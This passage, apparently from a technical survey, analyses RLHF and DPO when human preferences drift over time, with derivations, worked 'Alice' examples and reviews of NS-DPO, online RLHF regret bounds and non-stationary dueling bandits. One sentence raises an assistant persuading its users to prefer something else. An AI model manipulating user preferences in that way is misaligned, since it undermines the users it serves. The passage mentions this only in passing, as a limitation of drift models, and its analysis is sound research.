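Sun and colleagues are unusually explicit about where the randomness in labels comes from. They assume that every response has a fixed true utility and that the developer samples responses from the language model being trained. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each utility and always picks the response with the higher total. For every comparison, the difference between the annotator's two biases is an independent draw from a logistic distribution. An annotator who consistently favours long answers violates this independence assumption, because the same bias recurs in all of that person's labels.

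They also argue that a reward model used to pick the best of several responses only has to rank them correctly, so the exact shape of the noise matters less. They show that an ordinary classifier can replace the Bradley-Terry model. But the correct ranking is still based on one fixed set of utilities. If people's preferences reverse after they label the data, a model that learned the old order perfectly will pick the response they now like least.

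## The KL-regularized optimum and the derivation of DPO

The third stage of RLHF trains a policy to score well on the reward model without moving too far from a reference policy. This problem has an exact solution, which DPO uses to train the policy without a separate reward model. The solution also gives a formula for what a developer loses by keeping a policy after people's preferences have changed.

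### The reference policy, reweighted

For a prompt x, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the sum runs over every possible response y and π_ref is the reference policy. The KL divergence, KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) · log(p(y)/q(y)), is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Here β sets the strength of the penalty. It is not the β of the Boltzmann model, which measured how reliably people choose.

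Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best policy by putting the reward and the penalty into one sum:

J(π) = −β · Σ π(y | x) · log[π(y | x) / (π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β))].

The terms π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) do not add up to 1, so they are not yet probabilities. Dividing them by their total, Z(x), gives a proper policy:

π_r(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

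The objective then becomes

J(π) = β · log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_r).

Only the second term depends on π, and it is zero when π equals π_r. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and then normalized.

This argument holds r constant while π varies. Textbooks sometimes mention this restriction in passing. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that only one term in the problem depends on the policy being trained, and that the reward model and the reference model are fixed. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) gives the solution for a fixed reward function. If deploying a different policy changed what people wanted, Z and π_r would change with π, and setting the KL term to zero might not maximize the objective. A later section covers that case.

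Suppose Alice's assistant can refuse a request for fast food or place the order, and the reference policy does each half the time. In January, r/β is 2 for refusing and 0 for ordering. The weights are then 0.5 × e² ≈ 3.69 and 0.5, so Z ≈ 4.19, and the best policy refuses with probability 0.88. Its objective value is β · log 4.19 ≈ 1.43β. Always refusing would give more reward, 2β, but the KL penalty of β · log 2 ≈ 0.69β would reduce the objective value to 1.31β. The reference policy has no penalty, and its objective value is 1β.

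### The cost of a policy trained for an old reward

Now suppose the reward changes from r to r′, but the developer keeps using π_r. Under r′, the new optimum π_r′ has an objective of β · log Z′, and the old policy has β · log Z′ − β · KL(π_r ‖ π_r′). The cost of not retraining is the difference:

cost = β · KL(π_r ‖ π_r′).

This is an exact result for any two reward functions, provided the reference policy and β stay the same.

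By June, r/β is 2 for ordering and 0 for refusing, so the new optimum refuses with probability 0.12. The log-ratio of the old probability to the new one is 2 for refusing and −2 for ordering, and the cost is

β · (0.881 × 2 − 0.119 × 2) ≈ 1.52β.

All of this is lost reward, because the old and new policies are equally far from the reference. Under June's reward, the untrained reference policy falls short of the optimum by only 0.43β, so Alice would be better off in June with that policy than with one that had learned her January preferences perfectly.

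A smaller change in reward leaves the old policy much closer to optimal. If r/β is still higher for refusing in June, but by 1 instead of 2, the January policy's objective value is only 0.07β below the optimum. For small changes, this gap is approximately the variance of r′ − r under the old policy, divided by 2β. If Alice comes to like both responses more by the same amount, the variance is zero and the old policy is still optimal.

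The strength of the penalty affects both the benefit of training and the risk of a reversal. In this table, one response is worth 2 more than the other in January, and the preference reverses in June:

| β | Gain over the reference in January | Cost of keeping the policy in June |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.93 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

A strong penalty limits the damage only because it keeps the policy from learning much in the first place.

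### From the optimum to DPO

The formula for π_r turns a reward function into a policy. Rafailov and colleagues run it backwards. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π_r(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + β · log Z(x).

The normalizer Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, so nobody can compute it for a language model. Fortunately, the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards. Let r\* be the true reward and π\* its optimal policy. Substituting the formula for each response in a pair gives

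P(A preferred to B) = σ(β · log(π\*(A | x)/π_ref(A | x)) + β · log Z(x) − β · log(π\*(B | x)/π_ref(B | x)) − β · log Z(x)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). The two normalizers cancel, leaving

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β · log(π\*(A | x)/π_ref(A | x)) − β · log(π\*(B | x)/π_ref(B | x))).

The probability of a human choice now depends on two policies and no separate reward. DPO puts a trainable policy π in the place of π\* and fits it by maximum likelihood. If y_w is the response the person chose and y_l is the other one, the loss is the average over all pairs of

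−log σ(β · log(π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)) − β · log(π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x))).

The quantity β · log(π/π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward. The language model's weights parameterize this reward, replacing the earlier reward parameter θ.

In January, Alice favoured refusing in 88 of 100 comparisons. A reward model would score refusing 1.99 higher than ordering. With β = 1 and the half-and-half reference, DPO matches this difference when the assistant refuses 88 percent of the time, since log(π(refuse)/π(order)) is then 1.99. With β = 0.1, Rafailov and colleagues' usual setting, the log-odds of refusing would be 19.9 and the assistant would practically never place an order.

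Rafailov and colleagues also prove that writing rewards this way excludes nothing important. Adding any function of the prompt alone to a reward changes neither the choice probabilities nor the optimal policy. Among rewards that differ only by such a function, exactly one has the form β · log(π/π_ref), as long as the reference policy gives every response a positive probability. In their experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as PPO-based RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarizing posts and answering in dialogue.

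### What each step assumes

The normalizers cancel only if one reward function scores both responses. That assumption is reasonable when a person compares two responses in one sitting, but it can fail if a developer builds pairs from separate ratings. Suppose Alice rates refusing in January, when r/β is 2 for refusing and 0 for ordering, and rates ordering in June, when r/β is 0 for both. The normalizer is 4.19 in January and 1 in June. The two ratings differ by 2, but the policy terms account for only log(0.88/0.5) ≈ 0.57 of that difference. The remaining 1.43 is log 4.19, which DPO leaves out.

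The loss also uses the same π for every pair, so it assumes one reward function for the whole dataset. Rafailov and colleagues state this premise when they assume a "static dataset of comparisons" sampled from a single preference distribution. If each pair i came from its own reward rᵢ, the derivation would still work for that pair, but with its own optimal policy πᵢ, so no single policy could replace π\* in all the terms.

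Finally, every term uses the same reference policy. If a developer trains in rounds and uses the latest policy as the reference for the next round, the same labels imply a different policy each time. Suppose Alice's preferences stay as they were in January, β is 1, and the first round produces a policy that refuses with log-odds of 2. Training on the same labels then raises the log-odds to 4 in the second round and 6 in the third, so the probability of refusing rises from 0.88 to 0.98 and then to 0.998.

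If her preferences reverse, the new reference has the opposite effect. A developer who starts from the January policy and trains only on June labels gets log-odds of 2 − 2 = 0, so the assistant refuses half the time. The reference policy still carries her January preference, which cancels the preference in the June labels.

### Pairs from January and June

As before, a reward model fitted to equal numbers of labels from the two months gives the two responses equal scores. With β = 1, the half-and-half reference and flexible enough models, two-stage RLHF then produces a policy that refuses half the time, and DPO produces the same policy directly from the labels. This policy is not optimal for any reward that Alice ever had.

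The result isn't generally the optimum for her average reward either. If 80 percent of the labels come from January, refusing wins about 73 percent of the comparisons, and the DPO policy refuses 73 percent of the time. The average of r/β over the labels favours refusing by 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2, and the optimal policy for that average refuses 77 percent of the time. The two differ because the fit averages choice probabilities, which are not proportional to rewards. With two-stage RLHF, a developer who has dated labels could fit a reward model to each month and then decide how to combine them. In standard DPO, the number of labels from each month implicitly determines how the months are combined.

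DPO's gradient makes it hard for a policy to move away from old labels. Each pair has a weight of σ(r̂(y_l) − r̂(y_w)), where r̂ is the implicit reward, so pairs that the policy ranks against their labels count for more. Suppose the policy has reached June's optimum. A January label that favours refusing then has a weight of 0.88, while a June label that favours ordering has a weight of 0.12. Each of these January labels therefore pulls the policy back about seven times as hard as a typical June label holds it in place. This weighting is a sensible way to correct mistakes if the reward is fixed, but here it pulls the policy towards preferences that Alice no longer has.

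In a survey of these methods, Raheja and Pochhi report that when annotators differ, pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify the distribution of their preferences, and that rankings of three or more responses are needed. The same problem arises with undated labels from one person whose preferences changed, because a single comparison doesn't show whether the person made it before or after the change.

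### When the policy cannot represent the optimum

The derivation also assumes that the policy can be any distribution over responses, including π\*. A real language model has far fewer weights than there are possible responses. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) studies what happens when no setting of the weights gives the optimal policy. The analysis keeps a single true reward and allows unlimited data, so this problem is separate from drift.

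They prove that DPO picks the implicit reward whose predicted choice probabilities are closest to the true ones, measured by KL divergence, with each pair of responses weighted by how often people compared it. If the policy can represent the optimum, the weights don't matter, because one policy fits every pair exactly. Otherwise, the result depends on how often people compared each pair.

In their example, three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy chooses each with probability 1/3. The policy has one adjustable number, φ, and gives the responses probabilities proportional to e^φ, e^(−φ) and 1. It can therefore raise the first response only by lowering the second. Suppose β is 1 and nearly all the comparisons are between the first and third responses. Their rewards differ by 1, so DPO sets φ to about 1:

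| Response | True reward | Probability before DPO | Probability after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Second | 3 | 0.33 | 0.09 |
| Third | 1 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

The best response has become the least likely, and the average reward has fallen from 2 to about 1.85. Two-stage RLHF with an accurate reward model would make φ negative and raise the average reward. DPO would too if most comparisons were between the first and second responses. A company whose labelling questions changed between January and June could therefore get opposite results from DPO even if nobody's preferences had changed.

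*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) similarly concludes that when the policy class cannot represent the optimum but the reward model is correct, RLHF still finds the best policy available, whereas DPO may not. Collecting comparisons online does not close this gap. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that, in such cases, each learning method should approach the policy that best fits the preferences by its own criterion, which need not be the policy closest to the true optimum.

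Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to the implicit reward of each response in the data. It restricts these numbers to changes that would not affect the RLHF solution, at least for policies close to the reference. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on a general preference dataset and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of exam-style questions. Its accuracy was 25 percent before training, 27 percent after DPO and 39 percent after AuxDPO. When the training and test questions both came from MMLU-Pro, accuracy was 47 percent after DPO and 52 percent after AuxDPO, a smaller gap.

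AuxDPO would not solve the problem of Alice's reversal. With only two responses, the policy can already represent both the January and the June optimum. But it doesn't receive the date, and without the date it will fit the same pooled frequencies even if it is made more flexible.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, question the equivalence on different grounds. They argue that it holds only if the RLHF optimum favours the responses that people prefer, a condition that can fail if the reference policy strongly disfavours those responses. Suppose the reference refuses only 10 percent of the time, β is 1, and Alice favours refusing in 88 percent of comparisons. The optimal policy's log-odds of refusing are −2.20 + 1.99 = −0.21, so it refuses only 45 percent of the time.

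This is a problem for anyone who expects training to produce the preferred response. But it doesn't break the equivalence in this example, because DPO's loss is also lowest at 45 percent. The normalizers cancel whether or not π\* favours the preferred response. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF can also favour the dispreferred response, and describe this as the optimal trade-off between reward and penalty. They also argue that DPO's gradient weakens as the policy improves, so training may stall before the policy ranks the responses correctly. Their alternative adds a constraint to make the policy favour preferred responses, but its guarantee still assumes independent samples from one Bradley-Terry model. If Alice's preferences have reversed, such a constraint would enforce her old choices more firmly.

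### Discounting old comparisons

Son and colleagues adapt DPO to preferences that change over time. Earlier sections introduced their method, NS-DPO, which gives the reward a time index and older labels less weight. Their objective uses the reward at the present time, T:

J_T(π) = Σ π(y | x) · r(x, y, T) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

At any given time, the reward is a fixed function, so the derivation inverts the optimum and cancels the normalizers as before. The loss for a label from time tᵢ is the DPO loss multiplied by γ^(T − tᵢ − 1), where γ is between 0 and 1. A label from the latest step has a weight of 1. With γ = 0.95, a label from about 14 steps earlier has half that weight. As γ approaches 1, the method approaches ordinary DPO.

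The method still treats every old label as if the present reward had produced it. It limits the resulting error by making old labels count for less. Suppose Alice answers the same number of questions at each of 100 steps and her preference reverses as before, with β = 1 and the half-and-half reference. With unlimited labels, the probability of refusing would be:

| When her preference reverses | DPO | NS-DPO with γ = 0.95 | Present optimum |
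|---|---|---|---|
| Step 51 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Step 81 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.12 |

After a late reversal in Alice's preference, NS-DPO's policy is still far from the optimum, but it usually places the order, as she now wants, whereas DPO's policy usually refuses.

In the guarantee for NS-DPO, the variation budget B_T from the previous section takes the place of a fixed reward:

‖θ₂ − θ₁‖ + ‖θ₃ − θ₂‖ + … + ‖θ_T − θ_(T−1)‖ ≤ B_T.

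Here θₜ is the parameter of the policy that is optimal at time t. The budget limits only the total length of the path θₜ takes. If θ is a single number, one jump from 2 to −2 uses 4 units, and so do 100 steps of 0.04 in the same direction. A person who changes from 2 to −2 and back uses 8 units.

Son and colleagues assume that the developer knows B_T in advance and uses it to set the discount:

γ = 1 − √(B_T/(dT)),

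where d is the number of parameters. A larger budget means that the method should forget faster. The theorem also requires policies whose log-probabilities are linear in known features (apart from the normalizer), a reference policy that covers all the features, and a minimum and maximum number of labels at every time step. The prompt distribution and the reference policy must not change. In terms of the five conditions, the theorem relaxes the requirement that θ be constant over time and keeps the others.

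The bound on lost reward shrinks like n^(−1/4), compared with n^(−1/2) for a fixed reward, because the method heavily discounts old comparisons. The estimation error still shrinks like n^(−1/2), but only when measured by the discounted data. Those data provide less evidence about each feature, so converting the error into lost reward multiplies it by a factor that grows like n^(1/4). Son and colleagues point out that an earlier bound for DPO with randomly flipped labels also has the n^(−1/4) rate.

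In practice, knowing the budget may be the hardest requirement to meet. A developer could estimate past changes from repeated questions, but widely used datasets don't include repeated questions. If the developer sets the budget too low, γ will be too close to 1 and the theorem will no longer apply, while a budget that is too high makes the method discard useful labels.

### Experiments with simulated drift

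Son and colleagues tested NS-DPO in four settings. They measured accuracy as the share of test pairs that the policy's implicit reward ranked correctly. This measure shows whether a model has learned current preferences between given responses, but not whether its own answers have improved.

The simplest test simulated choices among 16 actions with eight features, with 20 comparisons at each of 100 time steps. The true parameter stayed the same for the first 33 steps, rotated gradually over the next 33, and then stayed at its new value. NS-DPO was more than 80 percent accurate for γ from 0.5 to 0.97, while ordinary DPO did worst. The parameter's path has a length of about 3.14, so the theorem's formula gives γ ≈ 0.94, which is within that range. DPO on a sliding window of recent labels eventually did about as well as NS-DPO, but took more training steps. Its best window was 33 time steps,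 roughly the time since the drift had ended, which a developer would not normally know.

The other three tests fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat, a 7-billion-parameter language model from Meta, and also covered 100 time steps.

In the GlobalOpinionQA test described earlier, preferences moved gradually from one country's survey answers to another's, and discounting raised accuracy from around 55 percent to above 60. The researchers kept only answers whose popularity differed by at least 0.2 between the two countries, which made the drift larger than for a typical question. They trained on 10,000 comparisons and tested on questions the model had not seen.

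In the UltraFeedback test, the labels switched from one reward model, PairRM, to another, ArmoRM, at step 51, 66 or 81. The test used general prompts and responses, with 10,000 comparisons for training and 500 for testing. The researchers also varied the share of pairs that the two reward models labeled differently, from 50 to 100 percent. When that share was 70 percent or less, NS-DPO and DPO did about equally well. The lead of up to 20 percentage points mentioned earlier required a higher share and a late switch.

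Outdated labels explain the size of that lead. If the change comes at step 81 and the models disagree on 95 percent of the pairs, about 76 percent of the training labels contradict current preferences. A method that weights all labels equally will mostly learn the old preferences. With γ = 0.95, the contradictory labels have only about 34 percent of the total weight.

The Helpful-Harmless test used prompts from a dataset about harmful requests, with 15,000 comparisons for training and 2,000 for testing. The early labels were based on helpfulness and the later ones on safety, and the two often conflict on such prompts. NS-DPO beat DPO and a related method, IPO, after a sudden change, and its lead was larger when the change was more recent. When the change was gradual, NS-DPO beat DPO by more than 10 points.

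However, the researchers set γ in this test with a formula that used the time of the sudden change. For a change at step 80, the formula gives γ ≈ 0.77, so each label from before the change has less than a hundredth of the weight of the newest labels. The test therefore shows how well discounting works when a developer knows roughly when preferences changed. The GlobalOpinionQA and UltraFeedback tests are better evidence of how well it works when the developer doesn't know, because they used γ = 0.95 throughout.

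Developers can also use data from people with different preferences without discounting it. In *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment*, Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) treat each language as a separate task with its own preferences. They train a starting point from which a reward model or a DPO policy can adapt quickly to a new language. With only 100 comparisons in the new language, this improved win rates by up to 33.4 percent over standard methods. Although Lin and colleagues did not test it, a developer could try the same approach with months in place of languages, so that January's labels would help the model learn June's preferences without counting as evidence of what those preferences are.

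Son and colleagues simulated the drift in all of their experiments. They chose the schedule of change and generated the labels before training began, so neither depended on the policy being trained. This matches the theorem, which treats the path of θ as given. Drift that is fixed in advance is a reasonable model of a news event that changes public opinion, but not of an assistant that persuades its users to prefer something else.

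NS-DPO also estimates preferences only up to the end of data collection. If preferences keep changing, even the optimal policy at deployment, π_T, will later fall short of the regularized optimum by β · KL(π_T ‖ π_t), where π_t is the optimal policy at the later time t. Avoiding that shortfall requires new labels from people who have by then been using the assistant.

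## Fixed preference oracles in online and iterative RLHF

In online RLHF, a developer keeps collecting labels while training the policy. Son and colleagues point out that a model trained this way can adapt when its users' preferences change, whereas their own method trains a model once and deploys it unchanged. But the main guarantees for online RLHF assume that the labels come from a preference oracle, a theoretical stand-in for the human that answers the same comparison with the same probabilities in every round, so they do not cover changing preferences.

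### The training loop and its regret

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the loop as a series of batches, each with four steps:

1. The developer fits a reward model to all the comparisons so far and computes the best KL-regularized policy for it.
2. This policy and a second policy each answer a batch of new prompts.
3. A person, or a model standing in for one, compares the two answers to each prompt.
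4. The developer adds the new comparisons to the old ones.

According to Xiong and colleagues, the developers of Claude and Llama 2 typically repeated the loop every week. The Llama 2 team started with 1.5 million open-source comparisons and kept them in the training mix as it added about 1.4 million new ones.

Theorists usually measure success by regret. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, define it over T rounds as

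R(T) = Σ [J(π\*; r\*) − J(πₜ; r\*)],

where J is the KL-regularized objective from the previous section, πₜ is the policy in round t and π\* is the best policy for r\*. Only πₜ has a time index. The definition scores every round with the same r\*, so it has no way to express that Alice wanted one thing in January and another in June.

With β = 1 and Alice's January preferences, the best policy is worth 1.43 and the half-and-half reference policy is worth 1. An assistant that used the reference policy for ten rounds and the best policy after that would have a regret of 4.3, however long it ran. The average shortfall per round stays the same if regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, but halves each time T quadruples if regret grows like √T. Chen and colleagues note that, under suitable conditions, a regret bound also gives a bound on the number of samples needed to find a good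 policy.

### Guarantees for a single reward function

Xiong and colleagues assume Bradley-Terry labels and a reward that is linear in d known features, with the same θ\* in every batch. They choose the second policy, the "enhancer", to produce responses whose scores relative to the main policy's are most uncertain, without letting it move too far from the main policy. They prove that after about d² / (γ²ε²) labels, ignoring logarithmic factors, at least one of the main policies is within ε of the best. As in the earlier bound for reward models, γ is small if some comparisons have nearly certain results. Both policies use the original reference policy in every batch, which avoids the compounding caused by making each round's policy the next round's reference.

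In their experiments, the reward model UltraRM-13B supplied the labels in place of people. A fixed reward model satisfies the theorem's main premise by construction, so the good results provide no evidence about how the method would perform with human labelers whose preferences drift.

An enhancer is hard to compute for a neural network. Xie, Foster and colleagues (*Exploratory Preference Optimization*, 2024) first show why something like it is necessary. The simplest alternative is online DPO, which samples both responses from the current policy and refits. If the reference policy rarely gives the best response, online DPO may never sample that response and so never compare it with another. For a problem with only two possible responses and β = 0.01, they prove that, for some reference policy, online DPO has a constant probability of staying at least 1/8 below the optimum for the first 134,000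 rounds.

Their method, XPO, compares a response from the current policy with one from the reference policy, and adds one term to the DPO loss:

α · Σ log π(ỹᵢ),

where ỹᵢ is the reference policy's response in round i. Minimizing the loss pushes probability away from these responses and towards others, unless the comparisons count against them. After T rounds, the best policy found so far falls short by at most order √(C · log|Π| / T), ignoring logarithms of T and a factor that depends on the range of the reward. Π is the set of candidate policies, and C measures how hard it is for one distribution of responses to cover everything those policies might do. The proof assumes that Π contains the optimal policy for r, and that r is the same in all T rounds.

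The factor that depends on the reward's range grows exponentially with that range. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* replaces it with a polynomial factor. This matters most for questions with objectively correct answers, where one response wins nearly every comparison.

Li and Yan prove that two common ways of choosing the responses can fail for a very long time. One is the online version of value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO), which favours reward functions under which the new policy would improve most on a chosen baseline. In their example, three responses have rewards of 1, 0 and 0, and the baseline mostly gives the best one. If the best response does not come up early, the optimistic fit scores it as low as possible, since no comparison contradicts this. The policy then almost always gives one of the two bad responses, and comparing those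 two gives no information about the best one. When the largest allowed reward is 1 and β is 0.1, there is at least a 16 percent chance that every policy stays 0.5 or more below the optimum for about 11,000 rounds.

XPO compares each new response with one from the reference policy, which avoids this problem but creates another. Suppose three responses have rewards of 10, 8 and 0, and the reference policy almost always gives the worst one. Both good responses beat it nearly every time, so the comparisons do not show which of them is better.

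Li and Yan's remedy is to compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, which improves as training goes on. For a finite set of responses to a single prompt, they bound the regret by

(τ + κ^β · T^((β+1)/(β+2))) × (a polynomial in the number of responses, the largest reward and log T).

The constants τ and κ describe how well the reference policy matches people's preferences. Whenever people favour one response over another by odds of at least τ, the reference must give the favoured response at least 1/κ times as often as the other. The exponent on T depends on the strength of the penalty:

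| β | Exponent on T | Extra rounds needed to halve the average regret |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 4 times as many |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 4.3 times as many |
| 1 | 0.67 | 8 times as many |

This is slower than the √T rate of earlier methods, but their bounds contain factors that grow exponentially with r_max/β. Li and Yan conjecture that any method that avoids such factors must have a slower rate.

### Logarithmic regret

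Other recent work instead proves bounds with a much better rate but a large constant. In *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) analyse a learner that uses the best policy for its current estimate, with no exploration bonus, and compares its responses with the reference policy's. They prove that its regret grows only like log T.

The KL penalty makes this possible because, as the previous section showed, a small error in the reward then causes a loss in performance proportional to the square of the error. Squared errors shrink roughly like 1/t, where t is the number of rounds, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … reaches only 7.5 after 1,000 rounds. Without the penalty, the loss can be proportional to the error itself, which shrinks roughly like 1/√t, and the sum 1 + 1/√2 + 1/√3 + … reaches 62 after 1,000 rounds.

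The penalty also keeps the policy exploring. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy for any reward function gives each response at least e^(−1/β) times as often as the reference does, so it keeps trying every response the reference can give. But the regret bound contains the factor e^(1/β). Li and Yan mention that the best values of β for InstructGPT were around 0.01 and 0.02. For rewards in this range, β = 0.02 would make the factor about 5 × 10²¹, so the logarithmic bound is too loose to be useful at that setting. The bound is consistent with Xie and colleagues' negative result for online DPO, which also concerns small β.

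Several papers extend the logarithmic rate:

- *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) proves it for an optimistic algorithm that sees only privatized labels, which a random mechanism sometimes flips to protect the people who gave them.
- *When Greedy Sampling Explores* (2026) removes the bound's dependence on the eluder dimension, a measure of how often new data can surprise a learner. It also confirms that deliberate exploration has the better guarantee once β is small enough.
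- Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, show that nearly logarithmic regret does not depend on using the KL divergence in particular. Other penalties with enough curvature also work, provided that the available responses cover all the features.

### A preference oracle without a reward

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) does not use a reward function. Its general preference oracle is a function P\*(x, a, b) that gives the probability that response a beats response b on prompt x. The only requirement is that the probabilities of "a beats b" and "b beats a" add up to 1, so the oracle allows cycles like that of the three friends voting on dinner.

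With a cycle there is no best response, so the goal has to change. Ye and colleagues set up a game between two policies, in which the first policy's payoff is

P\*(π₁ beats π₂) − β · KL(π₁ ‖ π_ref) + β · KL(π₂ ‖ π_ref).

The first policy is optimized to raise this number and the second to lower it. The target is the Nash equilibrium, where neither policy can do better by changing alone. In the example of the three friends, if the reference policy picks each dinner equally often, the equilibrium policy also picks each with probability 1/3. Any other policy beats it exactly half the time, whereas a policy that always picked A would lose two votes out of three to one that always picked C.

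The extra flexibility has practical benefits. Ye and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry reward model and a general preference model from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and the same data. The general model was 94.8 percent accurate on reasoning comparisons, compared with 87.8 percent for the reward model, and the two were about equally accurate on chat and safety. Three rounds of online training then produced a policy that beat an offline version 78 percent of the time, as judged by the preference model that had supplied the labels.

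None of this allows preferences to change, because P\*, like r\*, has no time index. Ye and colleagues note that earlier work on Nash learning assumed a "fixed and known preference oracle" and studied how to compute the equilibrium. They instead learn the oracle from labels, with a guarantee that some round's policy is within ε of the equilibrium, but the oracle they learn is still one function for all rounds.

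Dropping the reward does little to handle changing preferences, as Alice's case shows. She has only two options, so the Bradley-Terry model can already match any preference probability strictly between 0 and 1. A general preference model fitted to equal numbers of her January and June labels also gives 0.5, and the equilibrium policy refuses half the time if the reference policy does.

### How one proof pools the rounds

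Li and Yan's proof shows where the common r\* is needed. In each round, their algorithm chooses the reward function with the highest sum of log-likelihood and optimism bonus. Since r\* was also available, the chosen function must have done at least as well. Rearranging this inequality bounds the regret in round t by two quantities, apart from some noise that averages out:

- how much better the chosen function fits the past labels than r\* does, divided by the weight of the bonus
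- the error in the chosen function's predicted score difference between the two responses in round t.

To control both, the proof compares an arbitrary reward function r with r\* on all the data so far. Let pᵢ\* be the probability under r\* that the first response wins comparison i, and pᵢ the same probability under r. With high probability, for every r and every t,

log-likelihood of r − log-likelihood of r\* ≤ −½ · Σ KL(pᵢ\* ‖ pᵢ) + C · log T,

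where the sum runs over all comparisons up to round t, and C depends on the number of responses and the largest reward. A wrong reward function can therefore fit the data better than r\* by luck, but only by an amount that grows like log T. The responses in each comparison depend on earlier labels, which a martingale argument like the earlier one takes care of.

This inequality needs every label to come from r\*. When it does, label i changes the left side by −KL(pᵢ\* ‖ pᵢ) on average, which is never positive. If label i instead came from some other probability qᵢ, the average change would be

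KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ\*) − KL(qᵢ ‖ pᵢ),

which is positive whenever r predicts the label better than r\* does. Suppose the data consist of 1,000 January labels and 1,000 June labels from Alice, and r\* is her January reward. A reward function that scores both options equally then fits better than r\* by about 870. With ten times as many labels, the advantage is about 8,700, while log T has risen only from 7.6 to 9.9. Using her June reward as r\* gives the same numbers.

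The next step of the proof relies on pooling even more directly. It shows that after N comparisons of the same pair, the error in that pair's predicted probability, measured by KL divergence, is at most a constant times the bonus weight divided by N. N includes every comparison, no matter how old, which is correct when the reward is fixed because a label from the first round is as informative as one from the last.

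Xie and colleagues' proof also relies on a fixed reward r. The optimal policy's implicit reward matches r up to a constant for each prompt, so it has zero error on the comparisons from every past round. If r had changed between rounds, no policy could have zero error on all the comparisons.

### An oracle that reverses halfway

Suppose that each round an assistant asks Alice whether she prefers refusing or ordering, then chooses whichever option she has preferred more often so far. She favours refusing with probability 0.88 for the first 500 rounds, then ordering with probability 0.88 for the next 500. After 500 rounds, refusing leads by about 440 wins to 60. That lead of 380 then shrinks by about 0.76 a round and disappears around round 1,000, so the assistant makes the wrong choice for the whole second half. If each half lasts 5,000 rounds, the lead is ten times as large and takes about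 5,000 rounds to disappear.

Measuring this failure requires dynamic regret, which compares each round's choice with the best choice for that round's preferences. Suppose each wrong choice adds 0.38 to the regret, where 0.38 is the margin by which the better option's chance of winning exceeds one half. The assistant is wrong about half the time, so its dynamic regret is about 190 over 1,000 rounds and 1,900 over 10,000, growing in proportion to T. It has almost no regret relative to the best single choice in hindsight, because always refusing or always ordering would also have been wrong half the time.

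A KL-regularized policy changes more smoothly but has the same problem. The following table assumes 1,000 rounds, β = 1, the half-and-half reference and a Bradley-Terry model refitted every round to all the labels. The shortfall is measured against the best policy for Alice's new preference.

| Rounds since the reversal | Probability of refusing | Cost per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 1.52 |
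| 125 | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| 250 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 375 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

The average regret per round in the second half is about 0.8, so the dynamic regret is about 400. With 10,000 rounds it is about 4,000, because the policy moves ten times as slowly. Collecting fresh labels in every round does not prevent this if the old labels keep their full weight.

### What is possible when preferences change

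The theory of learning from changing preferences is best understood for dueling bandits, where a learner repeatedly picks two of K arms and observes which one wins. Unlike RLHF, this problem has no prompts or KL penalty. A common assumption is that some arm, the Condorcet winner, beats every other arm with probability above one half.

Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, divide the T rounds into M segments, each with its own fixed table of win probabilities and its own Condorcet winner. The learner knows neither the tables nor when they change. In one of their examples, several people share a music service account, so the preferences switch abruptly when a different person starts listening. They consider both strong regret, which averages the shortfalls of the two chosen arms, and weak regret, which counts only the better arm's shortfall and makes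 sense if the user can ignore the worse arm.

For weak regret, they propose the Beat the Winner Reset algorithm. It compares an incumbent arm with one challenger at a time, repeating the comparison until one arm reaches a target number of wins. The winner becomes or remains the incumbent, and the loser goes to the back of the queue of challengers. The target rises slowly as the incumbent wins more contests in a row, and returns to its starting value when the incumbent loses.

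Every contest starts from zero, so earlier wins give the incumbent little advantage. For Alice's two options, the target is 5 wins in the first contest and 19 in the hundredth, which begins after about 1,800 comparisons. If her preference reverses at that point, ordering will probably reach 19 wins within about 22 comparisons. An assistant that pooled all the counts would need roughly another 1,800 comparisons.

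Kolpaczki and colleagues prove that the expected number of rounds in which neither chosen arm is the current winner is at most

(21 · K · M / Δ²) · log(K + T),

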